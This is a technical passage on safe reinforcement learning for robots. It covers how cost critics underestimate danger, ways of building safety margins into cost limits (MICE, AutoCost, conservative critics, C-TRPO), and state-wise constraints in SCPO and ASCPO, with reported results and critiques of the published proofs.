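A critic whose errors average to zero can still underestimate the cost of the actions that a policy chooses. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 5, and the critic's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The action that looks cheapest has a predicted cost of about 1.9 on average, because choosing the minimum favours large negative errors. In symbols, with a separate error ε for each action,

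E[ min (Q_C + ε) ] ≤ min Q_C.

If the critic then uses this minimum as a training target for earlier states, the underestimate spreads backwards and accumulates.

Underestimating cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a robot whose critic underestimates the cost of a region will enter it and incur that cost. Overestimating keeps the robot away, which may lose reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which concerns learning from recorded data, adds that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as they preserve the ranking of actions. Preserving the ranking is not enough for a cost critic, because a cost limit applies to the actual amount.

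Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this bias in SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that reuses data from earlier policies. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes at intervals during training and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated cost on both example tasks, and the policies broke their limits. Replacing its estimate with a deliberately high one improved compliance with the limits. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also attributes the poor safety of most algorithms that reuse old data to underestimated cost.

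These findings apply less directly to CPO. SAC-Lag compares the critic's estimate with the limit, so an underestimate lowers the multiplier when it should rise. CPO obtains c from observed episode costs and uses the critic only for the advantages that determine b. If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the resulting error in the cost advantage is, on average over later states,

γ(1 − λ) [ e(s_{t+1}) + γλ e(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)² e(s_{t+3}) + … ] − e(s_t).

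The last term is the same for every action, so it does not bias the gradient. An error that is equal in all states does not bias it either. The gradient can be biased if the critic underestimates some regions more than others.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the critic's errors at later states add up to 0.83. Suppose the critic is accurate outside a hazardous area but underestimates the cost by 5 everywhere inside it. The estimated cost of entering the area is then about 4.2 too low if the robot stays there for a long time, but only 0.25 too low if it leaves after one step. Comparing predicted and observed costs separately near hazards and far from them is therefore a better test than comparing their averages over all states.

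### MICE: remembering dangerous states

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present underestimation of costs as a key cause of violations in CPO too. They estimated true costs by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, and found that CPO's critic consistently underestimated them during training on several tasks. The critic of PID Lagrangian, whose multiplier also responds to the current excess and to how fast cost is rising, had the same bias.

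They attribute the underestimation to choosing the minimum, which fits algorithms that search for the action with the lowest predicted cost. The effect is weaker in CPO because its critic learns the cost of the policy's actual behaviour. A critic that starts near zero, or lags behind a policy whose cost is rising, would also underestimate cost. The measurements establish the bias but do not distinguish between these explanations.

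Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation or MICE, adds an extra cost near states that were dangerous before. After each batch, the algorithm stores the states in which the robot incurred a cost. It compresses each state s into a shorter vector f(s) with a random matrix, which roughly preserves distances and makes comparisons faster. For a new state, it finds the ten nearest entries in memory and computes the intrinsic cost

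c_I(s) = √( Σ K(f(s), f(s_i)) ), with K(x, y) = ξ / (‖x − y‖² + ξ) and ξ = 0.001.

The intrinsic cost is √10 ≈ 3.2 if all ten entries coincide with the new state, about 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1 from it, and 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. The algorithm then normalizes these values.

The critic and the cost advantages use C + βc_I in place of the true cost C. The weight β rises when the critic underestimates and falls when it overestimates:

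β ← max( 0, γⁿ (β − α e_n / c_I) ),

where α is the critic's learning rate and e_n is the critic's error at update n, measured against observed discounted costs. The factor γⁿ makes the intrinsic cost fade away. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500, so it eventually switches off the correction even if the critic still underestimates.

Gao and colleagues need this fading for their proof that the critic converges to the true optimal cost values. The proof also assumes a finite process, a table in place of a neural network, and unlimited visits to every state and action. Their second main result bounds the violation after an update:

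J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where I is the discounted total of βc_I under the new policy. This is CPO's guarantee with the limit lowered by I, and it remains far too loose to explain what happens in training. The proof also has a gap. The constraint averages the intrinsic cost over states from the old policy, but the theorem counts it over states from the new one, without bounding the difference.

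### What MICE changed in training

Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to PID Lagrangian, and trained each version for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. Four tasks involved driving to goals or in circles, and four involved running under a speed limit. Overall, MICE improved compliance for both algorithms, with similar or higher returns. The main exception was Car Goal, where CPO alone earned more but exceeded its limit. On two harder button-pressing tasks, CPO with MICE met the limit better than CPO alone and earned a comparable return.

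MICE also brought the critic's error close to zero. A simpler correction trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction, just as the TD3 algorithm uses the lower of two reward predictions. When Gao and colleagues tried the two-critic correction with PID Lagrangian on Point Goal and Car Goal, it reduced the underestimate but did not remove it, and MICE controlled costs better. Violations fell further when the bias was smaller, which supports their account.

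MICE also tightens the constraint, however, because the predicted cost includes the intrinsic cost. A policy that stays further below its limit will have fewer violations even if its critic is no more accurate. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. The constants reduced the return, and 5 led to more frequent violations than 3. But a constant is the same in every state, so it cannot steer the robot away from danger and does not change CPO's cost gradient on average. A fairer control would be ordinary CPO with a lower limit, set to give the same average cost as MICE.

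### Training without a critic

If critic bias causes violations, removing the critic should make policies safer. Wagner and colleagues compared a Monte Carlo version of SB-TRPO, which uses only observed rewards and costs, with a version that uses critics and GAE. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | Violation-free, Monte Carlo, β = 0.75 | Violation-free, critics, β = 0.75 | Violation-free, critics, β = 0.8 | Safe reward, in the same order |
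|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 66% | 40% | 62% | 1.4, 5.9, 2.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 51% | 69% | 1.6, 5.0, 1.7 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 96% | 99% | 7.5, 10.2, 8 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 100% | 98% | 48, 0.67, 18 |

Here β is SB-TRPO's safety bias. At the same β, using critics instead of Monte Carlo made the policies less safe on the first three tasks but raised their safe reward. On Swimmer, critics made the policy slightly safer but left it with almost no reward. Raising β to 0.8 made the critic-based policies nearly as safe as the Monte Carlo ones on the first three tasks, with as much or more safe reward.

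A critic that underestimates danger would explain the first three results, but they could have another cause. The comparison changed the reward and cost critics together, and a less noisy reward gradient would also help the policy pursue reward more aggressively. Wagner and colleagues did not compare either critic's predictions with observed totals. Their practical argument for Monte Carlo is stronger, because training the critics made each update about 31 times slower. A test that kept the reward critic in both versions and removed only the cost critic from one would isolate the cost critic's bias.

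## Keeping the policy away from its limit

A policy that aims exactly at its cost limit will exceed it whenever the cost is underestimated. A designer can leave room for such errors by aiming below the limit, but this lowers the return. In the fork from the introduction, the route through the hazard adds 40 to the return and 10 to the cost, so lowering the cost by 1 lowers the return by 4. With a limit of 5, a robot that aims for a cost of 4 gets a return of 76 instead of 80.

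There are at least four ways to build in a margin:

| Margin | What it changes | Effect on reward in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | The number d | Large loss for CPO when the limit was below zero |
| Enlarged cost | The cost function | Lower reward with a cost designed for zero violations |
| Pessimistic critic | The cost advantages and the choice of actions | Slower learning when the limit was strict |
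| Reshaped trust region | The measure of distance between policies | Little or no loss compared with CPO |

### A lower limit

The simplest way to create a margin is to give the algorithm a lower limit than the real one. How much lower depends on the noise in the cost measurements. In the earlier example with 30 episodes per batch, true costs scattered around a limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 7.3, so half of all policies exceeded it. To cut that share to 5%, a designer would have to set the limit to about 13, which gives up almost half of the allowance. With 120 episodes per batch, a limit of 19 would be enough.

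If the real limit is zero, the lower limit has to be negative, and no policy can meet it. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tried negative limits in Safety Gym after finding that neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero cost with a limit of zero. CPO came close to zero cost with a limit of −0.1 and reached it with −1, but at −1 its reward fell significantly. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

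CPO loses reward because of its recovery rule. When the limit is −1, every policy exceeds it by an amount c of at least 1. Once the cost is near zero, no step in the trust region can remove that excess, so CPO takes only recovery steps.

He and colleagues explain that a negative limit barely changes the penalty in each PPO-Lagrangian update. This is probably true only at first. Under the usual update rule, a limit of −1 raises the multiplier by at least α in every iteration, even at zero cost, so the penalty should eventually outweigh the reward. The training runs may have been too short for this to matter.

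### Charging for danger in advance

Achiam and colleagues built CPO's margin into the cost function. They replaced the cost C with

C⁺ = C + wP,

where P is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, and w is a weight. The margin is the discounted total of wP, so it is large for a policy that often comes close to danger and small for one that stays away.

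The prediction comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. After each batch, the program trains it for 10 or 25 gradient steps to predict which states led to an unsafe one. The horizon T was 5 steps for the point robot in Circle and 20 steps for the larger robots. No prediction was used in the point robot's Gather task because its episodes last only 15 steps.

This margin can be very wide. Suppose the predictor is perfect, T is 20 and w is 1. If a robot enters the unsafe area for one step, its true cost is 1, but the 20 steps before it also cost 1 each, for a total of 21 before discounting. A limit of 10 would then allow less than one such mistake every two episodes, instead of ten per episode.

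An imperfect predictor can push the cost past the limit even when the agent is in no danger. In the ant's Gather task, the limit was 0.2 and episodes lasted 500 steps. If the predictor gave a 1% risk at every step, a weight of 1 on its predictions would add about 1.8 to the discounted cost, nine times the limit. Achiam and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for this task, which reduces the addition to 0.018, and a weight of 1 for the other tasks.

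In the previous section's comparison, this prediction compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation error, but CPO nearly met its limits without the prediction.

A designer could also assign a cost to approaching a hazard. He et al. tried a cost equal to the distance by which the robot moved closer to the nearest hazard at each step, and zero if it moved away. How well such a cost works can depend on the algorithm. CPO quickly reached zero violations with it but earned much less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward.

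AutoCost searches for the extra cost automatically. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that maps the robot's hazard sensor readings to a cost between 0 and 1. AutoCost trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each of 50 candidates, keeps the 10% with the lowest true cost, and randomly changes them to make the next generation. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, it selects those with the highest reward.

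The best candidate adds a cost when the robot is right beside a hazard. He et al. found it using a task in which a point robot had to reach goals among hazards. With this cost, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations on that task and on three others that were not part of the search, first with the point robot and then with a car. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the extra cost.

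The extra cost lowered the reward of both algorithms. Tripling the size of every hazard by hand, a simpler way to add a margin, also eliminated violations but lowered the reward much more. Each generation of the search takes 100 training runs, and the robot breaks its limit in many of them, so the method is practical only where a simulator is available.

### Critics that overestimate on purpose

A cost critic that underestimates danger leads the policy into dangerous states, so a critic that overestimates it should keep the policy out of them. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic for tasks in which a failure ends the episode. The cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the limit d applies to the probability of failing in an episode.

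The critic Q_C(s, a) predicts the probability of failure after action a in state s. Its training minimizes the usual prediction error plus

α ( E[ Q_C(s, a) with a from the current policy ] − E[ Q_C(s, a) with a from the recorded data ] ) × (−1).

This term rewards high predictions for the actions that the current policy prefers and low predictions for the actions in the data. If the critic could fit every state and action separately, each update would add

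α ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

to its target, where μ is the policy that produced the data. An action that the current policy takes twice as often as the data did gets an extra α. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the addition is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy matches the data. The critic is therefore most pessimistic where the policy has changed most.

The algorithm uses this critic twice. The policy update, a Lagrangian method inside a trust region, takes its cost advantages from the critic. The critic also screens actions while the robot runs. The robot samples an action and carries it out only if the predicted risk is at most

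(1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate).

If none of 100 samples passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. This is CPO's guarantee with the limit lowered by Δ/(1 − γ) and an allowance for sampling error. If Δ is large enough, the margin cancels the worst-case error and the new policy's failure probability is at most d.

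At the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the critic's overestimate Δ would have to be at least 14 times ε_C. The proof covers the worst case by setting ε_C to 2, which requires an overestimate of at least 28. The critic predicts probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overestimate by that much. The bound is a reason to prefer pessimistic critics, but it does not guarantee that a policy will meet its limit.

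The action filter is also least useful when failures are most frequent. With the limit of 0.03 used in the main experiments, an action passes only if its predicted risk is at most 0.0003. If the recent failure rate is above the limit, the threshold is negative and no action passes. The robot then takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk, but these predictions are very unreliable early in training.

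Failures occurred early in the experiments, even with a limit of zero. They fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the critic's errors at the start of training, and point out that a robot that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times.

The critic clearly helped. The five tasks included steering past traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs without falling. The new method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. CPO also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Stricter limits reduced failures but made reward grow more slowly.

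It is less clear how much of this comes from the deliberate overestimate. α controls the size of the overestimate, yet values from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance. However, a similar action filter based on an ensemble of 20 ordinary critics took longer to reduce failures, which suggests that some pessimism is useful.

### C-TRPO: a trust region that narrows near the limit

Milosevic and colleagues build the margin into the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a term to the divergence that grows as the predicted cost nears the limit, so a step towards the limit uses more of the allowed divergence than a step of the same length parallel to it.

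Let y = d − J_C(π_k) be the current policy's margin, and let u be the predicted change in cost under a new policy π. The new divergence is

D_C(π‖π_k) = D̄_KL(π‖π_k) + β Ψ(u),
Ψ(u) = φ(y − u) − φ(y) + φ′(y) u.

Here β sets the strength of the new term, and φ is a convex function whose slope becomes infinite as its argument falls to zero. Ψ is the gap between φ and its tangent at the current margin, so it is zero when the predicted cost does not change. Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x, which gives

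Ψ(u) = u − (y − u) log( y/(y − u) )

for u up to y. Beyond the limit, the divergence is infinite by definition. With β = 1, a predicted rise of 0.5 uses about 0.026 of divergence if the margin is 5, and about 0.153 if the margin is 1.

The update then maximizes the surrogate return subject to D_C ≤ δ, with no separate cost constraint. For several costs, one adds a term for each. The algorithm can estimate everything from the batch that CPO already uses. The margin y comes from the observed episode costs, and u comes from the reweighted cost advantages:

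u = 1/(1 − γ) · (1/N) Σ ( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) ) Â_C.

The right β depends on the units of cost, because multiplying y and u by 100 also multiplies Ψ by 100. Milosevic and colleagues multiply the discounted sum of costs by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 their recommended β of 1 corresponds to a β of 0.01 for the unscaled sum.

At the limit itself, Ψ equals y, which is finite, although its slope log(y/(y − u)) is infinite. If the margin is smaller than δ/β, the trust region can therefore reach all the way to the limit. The idealized version of C-TRPO is stricter. It exchanges the two policies in the divergence and uses the true new margin y′, which turns the extra term into

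y log(y/y′) + y′ − y.

This quantity becomes infinite as y′ falls to zero, so every policy in the idealized trust region is strictly within its limit. The algorithm cannot calculate this quantity because y′ is unknown until the new policy has run. Choosing φ(x) = −log x would also make the practical version infinite at the limit, but φ(x) = x log x performed better in experiments.

As β approaches zero, the extra term disappears for every policy predicted to be within the limit but stays infinite for every policy predicted to exceed it. The problem then becomes the same as CPO's, with a KL trust region cut off at the predicted limit. A very large β prevents the predicted cost from changing.

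### The step it takes

Like TRPO, C-TRPO replaces the divergence with a quadratic approximation. The second derivative of Ψ at u = 0 is φ″(y) = 1/y, so the matrix in the approximation becomes

H_C = H + (β/y) b bᵀ,

where b is the cost gradient. The step is TRPO's, with H_C in place of H. A standard formula for inverting a matrix of this form shows that the step points along

H⁻¹(g − νb), with ν = βr / (y + βs),

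where r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b as before. C-TRPO thus also puts a price on cost. With a wide margin the price is close to zero, and it rises smoothly to r/s, the price at which the predicted cost stays constant, as the margin disappears. CPO's price stays at exactly zero until the TRPO step would cross the limit.

The two-parameter example, with g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0), δ = 0.5 and β = 1, shows the difference:

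| Margin y | Step, CPO | Step, C-TRPO | Margin left, CPO | Margin left, C-TRPO | Gain, CPO | Gain, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.62, 0.74) | 4.29 | 4.38 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.44, 0.80) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.32, 0.85) | 0 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.99) | (0.09, 0.96) | 0 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Starting 0.6 below the limit, CPO moves straight to the limit, while C-TRPO uses about half of that margin. C-TRPO gives up some reward at first, but its later steps use most of the remaining margin. Setting a lower limit instead would give up that reward permanently.

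The quadratic approximation has no barrier at the limit, so a step can still cross it. If g is (1, 0), so that reward and cost rise together, a policy with a margin of 0.1 gets a step of (0.30, 0), which would put it 0.2 over the limit. The line search checks the full divergence, which is infinite beyond the limit, and shortens the step. With a very small β, only the line search enforces the limit, because H_C is almost equal to H and the proposed step is an ordinary TRPO step.

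The approximation is also symmetric, so near the limit it penalizes lowering the cost as much as raising it. This may be why C-TRPO needs hysteresis to avoid getting stuck at the limit when training starts from an unsafe policy.

### What the theory guarantees

The strongest results apply to an idealized method that takes infinitely many infinitely small steps. Its parameters follow H_C⁻¹g continuously, which makes the margin change at the rate

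dy/dt = − r y / (y + βs).

Close to the limit, the margin shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it never reaches zero in finite time. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy that starts within its limits stays within them, and that its return converges to the best that any feasible policy can achieve. If several feasible policies achieve this best return, the method finds the one closest to its starting point, measured by the idealized divergence.

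These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and costs, and a parametrization that can represent every policy. The practical algorithm instead takes fixed-size steps with a neural network and estimates the margin from a batch. If the true margin is 1 but the batch average is 5, the added term in H_C is five times too small. As in CPO, the line search cannot detect such an error.

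For a single practical step, the guarantee is much closer to CPO's:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + u + √(2δ′) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)², with δ′ = δ − βΨ(u).

The sum of the first two terms is at most d. The last term is CPO's penalty with a smaller radius, because some of the permitted divergence goes to the cost term. This last term is still far too large to rule out violations at ordinary settings.

### Results

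Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. In the first four tasks below, the robot earns reward for distance and incurs a cost for high speed. The other four are navigation tasks. The usual cost limit is 25.

| Task | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
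|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,099 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,824 | 2,834 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,513 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,669 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Car Button | 1.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| Point Goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Racecar Circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
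| Point Push | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

The margin barely reduced reward. On the six tasks where C-TRPO or CPO earned much reward, their returns were within 3% of each other. C-TRPO also finished within its limit on average across the tasks, while CPO did not.

The improvement in safety came mostly from the speed-limit tasks, where total cost regret fell by 74%. It fell by only 5% on the navigation tasks. Racecar Circle accounted for all of that reduction, and C-TRPO finished over the limit on the other three. This is probably because a robot's speed gives a steady signal of how close it is to the limit, while contacts with hazards are rare and make both the margin and the cost gradient noisy.

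P3O, which penalizes violations with a fixed weight, had lower overall cost regret than C-TRPO but often stayed well below the cost limit. On Racecar Circle it finished with a cost of 13.1 and a return of 0.9, compared with a return of 30.3 for C-TRPO. On Point Goal its return was 5.7, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO.

Hysteresis explains only part of C-TRPO's advantage over CPO. Milosevic and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without hysteresis. C-TRPO without it still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region contributes more than hysteresis does. Hysteresis also slightly reduced C-TRPO's return.

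In tests on the Ant task, return stayed high for values of β up to 1 and fell for larger ones, partly because the cost term is noisier than the KL divergence.

On the same task, they added random noise to the cost critic's predictions. Cost regret rose with the noise, but the final reward fell only slightly at a standard deviation of 0.5, so a designer who watched only the reward would hardly notice the problem. The noise averaged to zero, so a critic that consistently underestimates cost could do more damage than this test suggests.

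## Limits that must hold in every state

A limit on total cost does not control how bad any single moment can be. Suppose the cost at each step is how far a robot has driven into a hazard, and two episodes have these costs:

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2
0, 0, 1, 0, 0

The first robot skims the edge of the hazard five times, while the second drives deep into it once. Both episodes add up to 1, so a limit of 1 on the total allows either. If anything beyond 0.3 in any one state destroys the robot, only the first episode is acceptable.

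A state-wise limit applies to the cost of every step separately:

C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w for every t.

With w = 0.3, the first episode passes and the second fails. Limits of this kind suit tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) survey methods for them in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They call the underlying model a state-wise constrained Markov decision process.

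### Turning a maximum into a sum

An episode of 1,000 steps has 1,000 such limits, and CPO would need a cost gradient, a run of conjugate gradients and a multiplier for each. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a single limit on the highest cost in the episode. The resulting algorithm, SCPO, needs only one extra constraint, but CPO's theory applies to sums rather than maximums.

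SCPO gets round this by recording the highest cost so far, M_t, and charging only for increases above it:

D_t = max( C_t − M_t, 0 ), M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.

For the costs 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 this gives:

| Step | Cost | Highest cost before the step | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The increments add up to 0.5, the highest cost in the episode. The state has to include M_t, the highest cost so far, because a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the sum if all earlier costs were zero and nothing if an earlier cost was 0.5. With M_t included, the increments are an ordinary cost function, so SCPO can train a critic and estimate advantages for them as CPO does.

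Under this construction, once the robot has incurred a cost of 0.5, it can incur 0.5 again at every remaining step without increasing the maximum. If the cost is 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the probability of touching an obstacle at least once in an episode, so staying pressed against the obstacle counts the same as touching it once. A designer who also cares about the total cost needs a second limit for it.

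### The SCPO update

Let J_D(π) be the expected sum of increments, which is the expected highest cost, and let T be the number of steps in an episode. (The SCPO paper writes H + 1 for T, but H here is the Fisher matrix.) SCPO keeps CPO's objective and trust region and changes the cost constraint:

maximize E[ A^{π_k}(s, a) ]
subject to J_D(π_k) + T · E[ A_D^{π_k}(s, a) ] + penalty ≤ w
and D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.

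In the second line, s comes from the old policy's episodes with every step weighted equally. The penalty comes from a finite-horizon version of CPO's bound:

J_D(π′) − J_D(π) ≤ T · E[ A_D^π(s, a) ] + 2T² ε_D · E[ D_TV(s) ],

where ε_D is the largest average increment advantage in any state.

The analysis needs a finite horizon because the increments must not be discounted. With γ = 0.99, a peak of 0.5 at step 300 would count as only 0.025, and the increments would no longer sum to the maximum. Without discounting, CPO's factor of 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove the bound for γ below 1 using a sum that stops at the end of the episode, and this sum approaches the finite value T as they let γ approach 1.

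Substituting the trust-region radius gives a penalty of √(2δ) T² ε_D. The penalty printed in the paper is T times smaller because the derivation uses 1 as the sum of the state weights, when the sum is T. At the paper's settings of δ = 0.02 and T up to 1,000, the printed penalty reaches 200 ε_D and the correct one reaches 200,000 ε_D. The stated result that every update keeps the expected maximum within w therefore does not follow from the printed constraint. For a contact cost of 0 or 1, even the smaller penalty rules out every policy once ε_D is well above 0.005, unless the predicted cost is negative.

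The paper's guarantee for reward has a similar mistake. It states CPO's worst-case loss without one factor of 1/(1 − γ) that the paper's own bound implies. That factor is 100 at γ = 0.99.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the surrogate against measured values on a task with a point robot and eight hazards. The two overlapped early in training, and then the surrogate stayed about 0.001 above the true expected maximum, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. This is good evidence that the predictions were accurate on that task, but not that the worst-case bound is tight. A penalty of 200 ε_D would be that small only if ε_D were about 0.000005, so the plotted surrogate probably contained much less than the full penalty.

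### What a limit on the expected maximum allows

SCPO limits the highest cost in an episode, averaged over episodes. If nine episodes in ten have no cost and the tenth reaches a cost of 1, this average is 0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 0.1 even though one episode in ten reaches ten times that limit. Markov's inequality bounds how often this can happen. If the limit is w, the highest cost can reach u in at most a fraction w/u of episodes, so with w = 0.1, at most one episode in five can reach 0.5.

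The limit is still stricter than the SCPO paper's initial one, which applies to the expected cost at each step. If a robot makes contact on exactly one of ten steps, chosen at random, its expected cost is 0.1 at every step, but its expected maximum cost is 1.

### ASCPO: a limit on the mean plus the variance

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to limit how often individual episodes exceed w. Their algorithm, ASCPO, adds a multiple of the variance to the expected maximum. If E and V are the mean and variance of an episode's highest cost, the new constraint is

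E + kV ≤ w.

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P( highest cost ≤ E + kV ) ≥ 1 − 1/(k²V + 1),

for any distribution with a positive variance. For a single confidence level that covers every policy, the paper replaces V on the right with V_min, the smallest variance of any policy, and assumes that V_min is positive.

This assumption excludes the safest policies. A policy that never touches a hazard has a highest cost of zero in every episode, so the variance of its highest cost is zero. If such a policy exists, V_min and the guaranteed confidence are both zero.

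The confidence is also low for policies with a small but positive variance, because the margin kV shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the costs. With k = 7, the value used in the experiments, the confidence is at most 92% for costs between 0 and 1, because their variance is at most 0.25. If the highest cost has a standard deviation of 0.05, the confidence is 11%. A margin of seven standard deviations, instead of seven times the variance, would give 98% in both cases.

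The constraint can still be useful where its guarantee is weak. With a contact cost of 0 or 1 and a limit of 0.1, SCPO allows contact in 10% of episodes. ASCPO with k = 7 allows it in only 1.3%, since 0.013 + 7 × 0.013 × 0.987 is about 0.1. For a policy at that 1.3% limit, the formula guarantees only 38% confidence, but 98.7% of episodes are free of contact.

### Predicting the variance of a new policy

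ASCPO has to predict the variance V for a policy that has not run. It splits V into the average variance among episodes that begin in the same state and the variance between the averages for different starting states. The second part is large for a robot that sometimes starts beside a hazard, even if the robot always behaves the same way. The paper derives an upper bound for each part and adds k times the sum of the two bounds to SCPO's bound on the mean. If the total is at most w, then by the theorem an episode of the new policy stays within w with at least the promised probability.

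These bounds are much looser than CPO's. CPO's penalty is zero when the policy does not change, but the bound on the first part of the variance still adds twice the largest one-step variance in any state for every step of the episode. Both variance bounds also have a sign error in a penalty that contains the factor h(1 − h) for an episode of h steps. This factor is negative, so a larger policy change would appear to reduce the risk. Summing the underlying errors gives h(h − 1) instead.

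The working algorithm departs from the theory in several ways:

| In the theory | In the implementation |
|---|---|
| Divergence penalty in the objective | Trust region of radius δ |
| Largest change in any advantage | A constant chosen by hand |
| Weight on starting states, at most 1 | A positive constant chosen by hand |
| Maximum over all states | Average over recorded states |

Zhao and colleagues explain that the maxima were erratic and hard to estimate, and that averages made training more stable. The changes are reasonable, but the implemented algorithm no longer has the theorem's guarantee. It takes a CPO-style step with an added penalty for variance. When that step is infeasible, ASCPO takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

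### Learning from increments that are mostly zero

The critic for increments has to predict how much the highest cost will still rise. After the step with the highest cost in an episode, the correct prediction is zero. If 80 uneventful steps follow the four in the table above, the training targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and then 80 zeros. A critic that always predicts zero is right on 95% of these steps, but it gives the policy no warning that the highest cost will rise.

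SCPO discards zero targets at random until there are as many zero targets as non-zero ones. On a task with a drone and eight hazards, this raised the reward and brought cost close to zero. Repeating the non-zero targets instead did not give promising results.

Discarding zeros also makes the critic pessimistic. Suppose the highest cost rises by 0.4 after 5 of 100 visits to similar states and does not rise after the other 95. The correct prediction is 0.02, but if only 5 of the 95 zeros are kept, the critic learns to predict 0.2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from overestimating danger, as with the conservative critics in the previous section. The SCPO paper does not separate the two effects.

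ASCPO keeps this remedy and adds another. Within a recorded episode the targets never increase, so its training loss penalizes any prediction that is higher than the one before it:

penalty = weight × Σ max( 0, V_D(s_{t+1}) − V_D(s_t) )².

In tests on four tasks, this brought costs down faster and lowered the cost rate. However, a correct prediction can increase during an episode. If a robot has a 10% chance of reaching a cost of 0.5, the correct value is 0.05. If a wrong turn raises that chance to 50%, the correct value rises to 0.25. The penalty discourages the critic from predicting this rise, which is the most important information for a safe policy. The penalty helped on average, but a designer should check the critic's predictions just before hazards.

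### The experiments

The SCPO paper compares SCPO with eight other algorithms on 14 tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym, and the ASCPO paper compares ASCPO with eleven on 19 tasks. In every task a robot has to reach a goal. Hazards cost the depth of the intrusion, and pillars cost 1 for each step of contact. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps. Both papers averaged two random seeds and set every cost limit to zero. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training:

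| Task | CPO, 2023 | SCPO, 2023 | CPO, 2024 | SCPO, 2024 | ASCPO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 3.26 | 0.43 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
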